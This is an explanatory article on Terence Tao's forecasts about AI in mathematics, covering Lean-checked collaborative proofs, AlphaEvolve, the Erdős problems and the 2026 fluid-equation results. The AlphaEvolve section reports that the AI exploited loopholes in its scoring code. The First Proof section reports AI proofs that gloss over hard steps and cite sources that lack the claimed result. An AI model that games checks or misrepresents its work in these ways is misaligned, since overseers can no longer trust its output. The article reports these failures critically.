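# Terence Tao on AI in mathematics, its limits, and generative AI policy

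## Terence Tao and his forecasts of AI in mathematics

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union gives every four years to mathematicians under 40. His research is unusually broad, ranging from patterns in the prime numbers to algorithms that build MRI images from digital data. Since 2023 he has tried artificial intelligence tools in his own work, reported the results, and predicted what the tools would do next. Some of those predictions can now be checked.

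Tao grew up in Adelaide, Australia. He started calculus at seven, won a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad at ten, and had a doctorate from Princeton by 21. He made his name with a proof, written with the English number theorist Ben Green, about evenly spaced runs of numbers such as 7, 10, 13, 16. They showed that such runs inevitably occur among the primes, even though the primes seem to be scattered randomly.

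Unlike most mathematicians who have won medals, Tao gets asked about the future of the profession. Coda Story, an online magazine, calls him the field's de facto spokesperson and credits his ability to talk to both specialists and laypeople. He has kept a blog, *What's new*, since 2007, posts shorter notes on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, and lectures often. Since September 2026 the blog has also carried many guest posts, which give their authors' views and not necessarily his. Most of his forecasts are therefore in posts, talks and interview answers, and he didn't word them to be scored for accuracy.

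A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, code or proofs in response to a prompt. Its proofs may be wrong, and a wrong proof can read as smoothly as a correct one. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Tao mostly uses Lean, whose users share Mathlib, a library of checked mathematics.

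Formalization means rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language, which is fussy work. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett gives an example from Tao's first attempt, in autumn 2023. On paper, Tao could assert that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. In Lean, he had to find a lemma for it and specify whether each 3 was an integer, a natural number or a real number. Once a proof is formalized, a reader no longer has to trust the person or machine that wrote it.

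In November 2014, long before LLMs, Tao predicted on a panel that mathematicians might one day work in groups of hundreds, with computers instead of referees checking the results. Hartnett reports that the moderator and the other panelists found this harder to believe than the idea that we live in a simulation, which had also come up. Tao has since run projects of roughly this kind, including the Equational Theories Project. He was right about the direction, but he gave no date in 2014, so he gets no credit for the timing.

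### A co-author by 2026

Tao's best-known forecast is for 2026. He made it in *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, one of a set of essays that Microsoft published in June 2023 by people who had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, "when used properly", to be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research and "many other fields as well". He used the word "say" to mark the year as approximate. People who repeat the forecast tend to leave out his condition that the AI would have to work together with other tools, such as formal proof verifiers, internet search and symbolic math packages.

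The forecast was bold, given the AI of 2023. GPT-4 could read the opening pages of a preprint and suggest half a dozen intelligent questions for the speaker, but its own mathematics was often nonsense. Tao could normally recognize a hopeless argument by its style, but with LLM text he had to read line by line. He was hopeful because even the nonsense often mentioned the right concepts, so an expert could sometimes repair it into a correct and original argument.

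In September 2024, Tao tested o1, a model that OpenAI advertised as able to "reason". One question depended on a known result, Cramer's theorem. Earlier GPT models had mentioned relevant concepts but made up the details, while o1 identified the theorem and gave a perfectly good answer. Tao also tried a hard problem in complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, which he had once asked GPT-4 to help him write up. With a lot of hints, o1 reached a correct, well-written solution, but it did not find the key ideas on its own and made some serious mistakes. Tao likened the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

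Tao's comparison of o1 to a graduate student went viral, and he thought people misread it. In an October 2024 interview with *The Atlantic*, which the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024) reproduces, he said he had not meant that o1 equaled a graduate student in every respect. One version of his post has the words "static simulation of a" before "graduate student", which is a fair correction because a real student improves with advising and o1 did not.

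The same post contained a less noticed forecast. Tao thought AI might need only one or two more rounds of improvement, plus integration with tools like proof assistants, to reach the level of a "competent graduate student", at which point he could see it being of real use in research. The forecast proved fairly accurate. In Quanta Magazine's April 2026 article *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he said 2025 was the year AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". By February 2026 AI systems were solving more than half of a set of ten research-level questions, with varying amounts of human help, and the magazine called this arguably the moment they finished graduate school. It is unclear whether that took one or two rounds of improvement, since AI companies number their releases as they choose.

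### What he said in early 2026

In "The Edge of Mathematics", an *Atlantic* interview of February 24 in the deadline year, Tao said that events had run a little ahead of his expectations. He also complained, in a remark that Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026) quotes, that an AI usually either gives no good indication of how confident it is in an answer or declares itself completely certain.

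In March, Tao told a conference at UCLA's mathematics institute, IPAM, that current models were "ready for primetime". OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports that he thinks so because AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in mathematics and theoretical physics. OpenAI sells the product and may have an interest in choosing favorable quotes, but the article also reports that he calls the models useful assistants and not peers.

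In *Terence Tao*, published on March 20, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brings up Tao's 2023 forecast, which he remembers as a prediction that AI would be "like a colleague". Tao corrects the wording to "A trustworthy co-author if used correctly" and says he is "pretty pleased" with how it turned out.

Tao's papers now have more code, more pictures and deeper literature searches, and he estimates that writing one without AI would take five times as long. But he wouldn't write papers that way without AI, and a paper like the ones he wrote in 2020 would not be much faster to write today. He still used pen and paper for the hardest part of a problem.

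He also made several new predictions to Patel:

- Within a decade AI will be able to do much of what math students now spend their time on, and much of what fills today's papers. Mathematicians will then find that this "wasn't the most important part of what we do".
- Humans working with AI "will dominate mathematics for a lot longer".
- If a problem like the Riemann hypothesis falls, he can see it falling to "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools". He thought fully autonomous, one-shot attempts were the wrong approach.
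- AI may get lucky on a few of the hundreds of prestigious problems. People will then try the same tools on their own favorite problems and see a success rate of 1% or 2%, the rate he reported from systematic trials on the Erdős problems, a large online collection of questions.

### A conjecture with blanks in it

By August Tao had grown more careful about what such predictions mean. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, states an "AI Capability Conjecture" in what he calls template form. The conjecture is roughly that at some point soon, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, manage some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and filling the blanks differently gives a different conjecture.

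The claim "AI can do mathematics" can't be tested until somebody specifies which tasks it covers, at what cost, with how much help, and how often the AI must succeed. Suppose a tool solves 2% of the open problems it is given. A company that runs it on a thousand problems will have about twenty solutions to announce, while a mathematician who runs it once, on the one problem she cares about, will almost certainly get nothing. They would give opposite verdicts on the claim, and neither would be mistaken. The claim is trivially true if any success at any cost counts, but a single failure refutes it if the AI must succeed at every task, every time, unsupervised.

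What mathematicians should do depends on which version is true. Tao says that if even the weak versions are false, they can more or less carry on as before, and if the strongest are true, their present culture becomes very hard to sustain. Mathematicians can't tell from most of the public evidence which version they are looking at. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost, and how close the problem was to something already in print.

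Tao therefore takes his evidence from one experiment that supplies the missing details. In First Proof, working mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the round Tao cites, which had ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses" from academic teams, meaning code that calls public models many times and combines their output. Each system got the problems once and had up to 24 hours, with no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the answers as a journal would, with at least two experts per answer, none of whom knew which system had written it.

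For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For one of the seven, in the theory of random differential equations, a system found a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Harvard FAS reports that the computing cost $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and $3,186 for the most successful harness, or about $12 and $320 per problem, which agrees with Tao's "tens to hundreds of dollars".

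The score of seven, though, is the combined result of four systems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven answers "basically right", and Nature judged that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. But the organizers had already tried the problems on several somewhat weaker models, which solved none, so the set was harder than ten problems drawn at random.

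According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees found that the systems tended to work out the routine steps meticulously and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing, terminology and even labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it. The test covered only proving given statements, and the organizers say they have no good way yet to measure whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or definitions.

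### How the forecasts held up

Tao's co-author forecast was good. He got the year right, and he was right that search and other tools would matter, which was not obvious from using a chatbot in 2023. The word "trustworthy" is less convincing, because an AI collaborator that glosses over the hard step and can't indicate how likely it is to be right has not earned much trust. The forecast therefore depends on the qualifier "when used properly". Tao deserves credit, but if proper use includes having someone check every line, the forecast could hardly have turned out wrong.

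His March 2026 predictions look worse because they were too cautious. He had told Patel that solutions by AI alone had stopped appearing, at least until the next big advance in the models. That advance came quickly. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, in May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, perhaps the best-known problem in discrete geometry; in July Claude produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions; and in August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. He had also expected a success rate of only 1% or 2% on people's own favorite problems, but in June AI solved seven of the ten First Proof problems. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is not quite fair, because the First Proof problems all had short proofs that somebody had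 already found, and a favorite open problem may have none.

Tao's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was more accurate. A mathematician working with Claude settled the hypothesis in November 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem with far less human guidance. But Tao had offered that forecast as one scenario among several, with no date.

The remaining forecasts are too vague to score. "A lot longer" has no end point, and nobody has said how to measure who "dominates" mathematics. In his 2023 essay, Tao also predicted "shocking demonstrations" and "embarrassing mistakes", but that prediction is so broad that it could hardly fail.

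### Tsimerman's two years

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, is much less guarded. He told Quanta Magazine that AI will be "better than mathematicians at doing math within two years", or by July 2028 (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). Earlier that year, he stressed how unsure he was and thought AI might be better at proving things in two years and at every part of mathematics, including choosing problems, in perhaps five.

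He has acted on this belief by no longer taking graduate students, because he worries about training them for a career that may not exist, and by joining the safety team at OpenAI. The job looks more like a result of his forecast than its cause, though it could give him a stake in AI looking powerful.

Tsimerman's claim is also imprecise, since "doing math" could mean several things, but he has chosen a fairly strong meaning and given a date, so his forecast can be clearly wrong in a way that most of Tao's can't. Much of their disagreement is about what happens after AI takes over a task. Tao told Patel that mathematicians once solved differential equations by hand for physicists, then moved on to other problems when computers took over that work. Yu Deng, another of the 2026 medalists, expects this to happen again, with AI doing the technical details and people continuing to redefine what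 counts as a technical detail.

Tsimerman told Understanding AI that people first said AI would never do math, and then that it would manage contest problems but never research. The argument from history holds only if there is other work left to move on to, and Tsimerman expects AI to get good at that work as well. Greg Burnham, who studies AI capabilities at the research group Epoch AI, told the same reporter that AI could stall at truly new ideas or keep improving, and that the evidence so far fits both possibilities.

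## How he uses AI with computer-checked proof, and where the tools fail

Tao works with unreliable helpers, human or artificial, by breaking a proof into small pieces and having Lean check each one. Each project starts with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical English that lists the definitions and lemmas the proof needs, shows which depend on which, and links each to its counterpart in Lean. Contributors then pick a lemma and try to prove it, by hand or with any software they like, and Lean accepts or rejects the attempt. Once every lemma is proved, so is the whole theorem, because each lemma is stated in the exact form that later steps use.

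Nobody has to trust the contributors, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each deduction against the rules of logic. Everything outside the kernel, including LLMs, only proposes proofs, so a bad contribution wastes some time but doesn't put a false lemma into the project. Bolan, Breitner, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Equational Theories Project* that kernel bugs do occur, though rarely.

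In 2023 he ran an early project of this kind on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which he had just proved with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. Roughly, the result is that if adding a set's members to one another produces surprisingly few different sums, the set must be close to a very regular one. Tao posted lists of unproved lemmas on the Lean community's chat forum, volunteers claimed them first come, first served, and he recorded the claims by hand. The volunteers spent much of the first few days agreeing on how to express Shannon entropy, a measure of information that the proof relies on. Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, later added two lemmas.

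Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches what its author meant. According to *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's system went through a few chapters of Tao's own Lean textbook and found four exercises that were false as written, with a counterexample to each. A false statement is still well formed, so people notice the mistake only when they try to prove it. If the faulty statement happens to be provable, they may never notice.

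A Lean check also doesn't establish whether a theorem is new or worth having. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Tao among its senior authors, therefore treats a checked proof as only part of the evidence for a research claim. Somebody must also compare the formal statement with the original problem and search the literature.

### Twenty-two million implications

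The Freiman–Ruzsa volunteers had a finished proof to translate. In September 2024, Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to try the same method on unanswered questions.

The project studies operations that combine two things into one, as addition does, with no assumptions about how they behave. A law is an equation that an operation may or may not satisfy. The commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, uses the operation twice, and the associative law, x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z, uses it four times. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications to prove or refute.

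One of these is easy to settle by hand. Does the commutative law imply the associative law? Take NAND, an operation from computer logic that gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so NAND is commutative. But the grouping does make a difference:

- (0 NAND 0) NAND 1 = 1 NAND 1 = 0
- 0 NAND (0 NAND 1) = 0 NAND 1 = 1

So NAND is commutative but not associative, which means commutativity does not imply associativity. The same table refutes every other implication from a law NAND satisfies to a law it breaks.

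Participants refuted most of the false implications this way. A brute-force search through every operation on at most four elements took 165 hours of processor time and refuted about 13.6 million implications with 524 tables. For the true implications, the participants used automated theorem provers, an older kind of software that searches for proofs by fixed logical rules, without a language model. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so 10,657 direct proofs covered about 8.2 million true implications.

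People proved very few implications by hand. They chose the strategies, wrote and ran the programs, and worked on the cases that automated methods could not settle, including perhaps two dozen false implications that took delicate, one-off constructions to disprove. The hardest took several contributors several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

LLMs contributed little to the project. They helped write its web pages and completed lines of Lean code, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. Bolan and colleagues found that on most of the difficult cases, LLMs suggested nothing useful that the participants couldn't already propose. A small neural network trained on the results predicted whether one law implies another with 99.7% accuracy, but it got about 66,000 implications wrong, with nothing to show which ones.

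The project finished its main task on April 14, 2025, with more than fifty contributors, many of whom had never met. Many of their informal proofs contained errors, which Lean kept out. Lean checked only the 10,657 direct proofs and 586,925 refutations. Ordinary programs outside Lean worked out the rest of the 22 million from those, which leaves a small risk of error.

### AlphaEvolve and its loopholes

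Tao could use Lean's existing rules, but in his next large experiment he and his co-authors had to write the checks themselves, and the AI found loopholes in them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes tests of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most of the problems involve finding an object that is as large, small or dense as possible.

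AlphaEvolve needs a few simple starting programs and some scoring code. An LLM rewrites the better programs, the scoring code runs and scores each new version, and the high scorers are rewritten in the next round. One task might be to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a four-sided loop. Tao and his coauthors mostly evolved programs that search for such a network, rather than programs that draw one directly. Each search program had a fixed time limit and started from the best network found so far. One slow, expensive LLM call can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

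AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it for several. It fell short on others, and the authors published those failures too. The improvements were often modest. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, it refined only the smaller terms of the known bounds. In three dimensions, another AI then proved that one of its constructions worked, and a third formalized the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the third AI could not formalize the proof, so the authors checked it by hand.

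The loopholes came from the scoring code. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is positive everywhere. A program can't test every point, so it might test a grid of them. A function that dips below zero only between the grid points then scores well without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and conclude that designing the scoring code is a critical part of the work.

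AlphaEvolve always did much better with advice from a user who knew the subject. In one case it stopped well short of the size of a known construction. Tao and his coauthors ran it again, telling it only that a better size was possible, and it eventually found several constructions of that size. They judged that it excels at results already within reach of current mathematics and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

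### Erdős problem 728

The Erdős problems were a broader test, because most of them require a proof and not just a good example. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. On the site, "open" has only ever meant that Bloom and his readers don't know of a solution. According to Scientific American, a page Tao started lists about 100 problems as moved to "solved" with AI's help in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions already in print.

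Old solutions are easy to miss. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by an LLM alone. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

Their next attempt, problem 728, went better. Sothanaphan (2026) describes the attempt and explains the proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The original wording was flawed because it allowed trivial answers. If b = n, the condition becomes that a! n! divides n! a!, which is always true, and the gap is a, which can be any size. Lean would certify this answer, but Erdős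 is unlikely to have intended it.

On January 4, 2026, Barreto posted a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had found and Aristotle had formalized in Lean. The proof settled one reading of the vague question, and the site's users decided it was only a partial result. They agreed on what Erdős probably meant, and Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. By January 6, Aristotle had produced a formal proof that the gap can reach any fixed multiple of log n, even when a and b are both well below n.

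The proof first reduces the question to whether a certain number divides the middle binomial coefficient C(2m, m), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. It then checks one prime at a time. By Kummer's theorem, a prime p divides C(2m, m) as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 twice, and adding 3 + 3 in binary takes two carries. Large digits produce carries, so the proof needs an m with plenty of them in many bases at once. A counting argument shows that unsuitable values of m are too rare to fill the range from M to 2M, so a suitable one exists.

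The number theorist Carl Pomerance had used much the same method in an earlier paper on the same binomial coefficients. When the site's users asked him about the AI proof, he replied that his own argument plus one lemma, which was identical to a lemma in the AI's proof, should give a similar result. He then wrote up the argument and got a slightly stronger result.

Tao called the AI's solution to problem 728 a milestone, produced "more or less autonomously", but said in the same post that similar results by similar methods already existed. That seems right. Nobody found a solution earlier than the AI's, but Pomerance could evidently have solved the problem in days if anyone had asked him.

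The combination of LLM and Lean can also repair mistakes that people miss. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the mathematicians gave Aristotle a proof drafted by ChatGPT and got back a complete Lean version. They later noticed that a key step in the draft was wrong. Puzzled that Lean had accepted the proof, they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

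### Failures that nobody reports

Like companies, individuals tend to announce only their successes, since someone who tries an AI on an open problem and gets nowhere has little reason to say so. Tao (2026) made this point in a January 17 post and praised a public database that records both failed and successful attempts on the Erdős problems. In the same post, he gave the success rate of 1% or 2% that he later repeated to Patel, and noted that the successes were mostly on the easiest problems. The database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, marks a problem "solved" when a model claims to have solved it, so its results also need to be read with care.

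According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao noticed that solutions tended to be simpler where AI had done more of the work. He attributed this partly to selection, because AI working alone can try hundreds of obscure problems, some of which are easy ones that nobody had bothered with.

Most wrong answers never reach the public. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind sweep of the Erdős problems in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct". Formal proof filters out incorrect solutions, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI published complete Lean proofs of all ten results when it announced them in August 2026. The company put the cost at under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026)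 noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems had cost $2,000 without being solved.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite Tao's complaints about hidden failures, costs and human help, and try to address them. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, the hardest and most interesting he could find among those still open in August 2026. Each of five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget and no human guidance, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four solved none.

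### What later models changed

That 3% soon understated what AI could do. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. Many of those solutions came in a single OpenAI release that month, which was not subject to the test's $300 limit.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the release contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems tried, a rate of roughly 9%. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI got most of them from one prompt to one agent. The 9% rate isn't directly comparable with Tao's 1% or 2% in January, because the problems were different and some of the 372 results are only partial solutions. But OpenAI did disclose how many problems it tried, as Tao had asked.

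Tao's remark that AI succeeded mostly on the easier problems is also out of date. Bloom used to object to treating his website as a test of AI, since many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He and Adamczewski now call AI's solution of three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a "watershed moment". The unit distance counterexample used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Six months earlier, AlphaEvolve's users had thought this sort of idea was beyond its reach.

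Formalization has also become much less tedious. *LeanMarathon* describes AI agents that formalized two research papers on Erdős problems in Lean, proving 258 lemmas and theorems.

A formal statement can still differ from what it was meant to say. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three other proofs, and 14 had needed repairs. Better models can help check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, but someone who knows what the question was for still has to make the final judgment. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

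### Harris's objection

In *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, Michael Harris, a mathematician who writes about the social side of his field, responds to "Machine-Assisted Proof", Tao's article in the January 2025 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Harris grants that Tao makes "a pretty good case" for the tools, but thinks he leaves out the most important part of the subject, which is that technology companies and their investors decide what gets built and expect a return. He objects that Tao writes of what will happen "as technology advances", as if nobody directed those advances.

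Harris also dislikes Tao's term "project manager" for the person who coordinates a large collaboration, and he doubts that splitting up proofs will open mathematics to outsiders. He points to Gaspard de Prony, who organized the calculation of logarithm tables on an industrial scale and marveled that his least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. Harris says the article never mentions energy use, and he would like proposals to mechanize mathematics to carry energy ratings, as new appliances do.

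Tao had partly conceded the point about companies in a London lecture that Harris quotes. He said that academics can't compete with industry in building the biggest models, that current models use a lot of energy, and that public money could fund research on lighter models that run in a laboratory. That is a sensible hope, but it leaves open how mathematicians would get the money or the control.

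The best reply to Harris is the Equational Theories Project, which was very different from de Prony's workshop. Machines did the repetitive work while people, some without graduate training in mathematics, chose their own lines of attack without asking permission. The project also relied on older provers that don't need a giant model. Harris's worry about control is harder to answer. Until the spring of 2026, most of the new AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots, which surprised Bloom. The biggest results since then have come from OpenAI's unreleased models. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them.

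## Why he thinks solving problems is not enough

Mathematicians want more than to see problems solved. Otherwise, Alon would have had reason to celebrate. In his August 2026 essay, Tao tries to say what else they want. He assumes that a fairly strong version of his AI Capability Conjecture is true, so that he can set aside the question of what AI can do and ask what mathematics is for.

Tao compares the present with the early twentieth century, when Russell's paradox exposed a contradiction in the informal way mathematicians reasoned about sets. They had to spell out rules they had taken for granted, and doing so strengthened the subject. He thinks AI will make mathematicians spell out their goals in the same way. His partial list of goals includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training students, sustaining a community and creating things of lasting beauty.

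In the past these goals advanced together. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, which other people learned and taught to their students. A textbook would follow, and occasionally the theory proved useful elsewhere. A hiring committee could therefore use the problems a candidate had solved as a proxy for contributions that are harder to count.

Goodhart's law is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A university that promotes people for the number of papers they write will get more papers, but probably with less substance in each. Similarly, if AI companies and mathematicians pursue solved problems for their own sake, Tao expects the number of solutions to rise sharply while the other goals see no progress or suffer.

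He gives two reasons why AI makes this likely. The technical reason is that generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. AlphaEvolve did this when it found loopholes in its scoring code. The economic reason is that the AI industry rewards achievements that companies can demonstrate, quote and benchmark, and solving a famous problem is an ideal example. The economic reason looks stronger, because Lean closes most of the gap between a proof that looks right and one that is right but doesn't change the incentives.

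Leslie Ann Goldberg, an Oxford computer scientist, mostly agrees with Tao. But in *Mathematics and AI* (2026), she doubts that mathematicians ever consciously treated problems as a proxy, and suspects they just hadn't thought hard enough about their purpose. That seems likely, and it makes Tao's point more worrying, because people who don't know they are using a proxy won't notice when it stops working.

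### Five stages, and a queue at each

Tao starts with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and amends it whenever it would reward something mathematicians don't want. He ends up with five stages: generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and canonicalization.

AI has made generating proofs much faster, but a demand for more solutions also brings in more wrong ones, so someone has to verify the proofs. Any mathematician with a public email address was already getting a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

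AI also speeds up verification by formalizing proofs. Yang-Hui He (2026) describes one case in *Calabi-Yau at 50*. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College began a project, with several years of funding, to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By September 2026 Claude had formalized it in eleven days, in about fourteen million lines of Lean. Even so, unchecked proofs accumulate. When Tao wrote his essay, the Erdős problems site had dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct, and no expert had volunteered to check a substantial number of them. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs themselves.

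A proof may be verified without anyone understanding it. Goldberg compares a Lean proof to walking directions that tell you to pick up your left foot, move it six inches and avoid the pebble. You could follow them to your destination without learning the route. Exposition is meant to explain the route, and Tao finds AI's record here mixed. Its spelling and grammar are nearly flawless, but it spends too long on trivial steps, rushes through the new ones, and often omits the overview that would help a reader decide whether to read on.

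Tao expects AI to get better at writing, but he thinks this could create another problem by hiding where a proof is difficult. Human authors usually leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that has clearly been redrafted several times. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. If AI polishes them away, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and the proof is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

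Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he learned how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought out more of them. But Tao is one of the readers who got through. Others presumably gave up, and a clearer paper might have kept them. An AI could also mark the hard steps if asked, provided it could tell what people find hard.

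Next, other mathematicians have to accept the result, which means digesting it and using it in their own work. AI can filter out papers with missing references or incoherent arguments, but Tao doesn't think journals can do without human referees, who are volunteers and get little credit. If AI produces a hundred good papers a week in a field whose referees can read ten, the backlog grows by ninety papers a week, and generating proofs faster only makes it grow faster.

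In the last stage, canonicalization, mathematicians spend years restating a result in its natural generality, finding "its right proof rather than its first proof", connecting it to neighboring results and putting it in textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI can help least. Many applications have to wait for it. AI also depends on it, because the models learned their mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries tidying up.

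Tao calls the resulting state proof abundance, or "proof indigestion". Journals, prizes, hiring and the custom of crediting whoever proves a result first all date from a time when proofs were scarce. He admits that some of the strain is older than modern AI, since the literature was already growing too fast and referees were already hard to find.

### What happened to the fluid equations

The Euler and Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Only the Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey pour slowly. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite in finite time.

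On September 3, 2026, Tao warned that AI might spoil this problem. He had thought it was on track to be one of the best examples of AI helping mathematicians both find an answer and prepare the next round of progress. The answer has little practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already have good software for fluids and know its limits. The problem is valuable because of the ideas people find while working on it. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would settle the question without supplying those ideas, and few people will spend years on a question that already has an answer.

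People can do this kind of damage without AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay Tao cites, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He had already left academia and hoped some young mathematician would write it up. He later realized that claiming the result had removed anyone's incentive to write it up.

Four days after Tao's warning, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Tao called it a remarkable achievement. They built the flow in rounds, using a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Each round adds small, rapid ripples to the existing flow. The slower parts amplify the ripples exponentially, while the ripples barely disturb the slower parts. Just before the next round, the ripples grow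 strong enough to dominate. AI contributed a good deal, but Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Tao over the phone.

The next day, OpenAI announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, also with an outside force (Guillen, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, 2026). Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work.

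Tao's reaction, which Willison (2026) quotes, was mostly about incentives. He repeated an earlier complaint that AI is using up good, fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He added that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science. He was generalizing from one disputed case, but people may well stop sharing even if Buckmaster's account is wrong, because they may still fear the same thing happening to them. Three days later Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists took the complaint to the AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

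The fluid problem took slightly longer to exhaust than Tao had feared. By November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster had relied heavily on AI to prove blowup with no outside force for the Navier–Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, for the Euler equations. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), a short post, ranks the three results by how "digested" they were.

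- The Euler proof came first, because it has both a version that people can read and a version in Lean.
- The Navier–Stokes paper is "technically human-readable". Its general strategy is clear: compute an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. But Tao thought the proof still needed a proper professional write-up.
- The Riemann proof came last. It existed only as an enormous body of Lean code, and people were still trying to work out its strategy.

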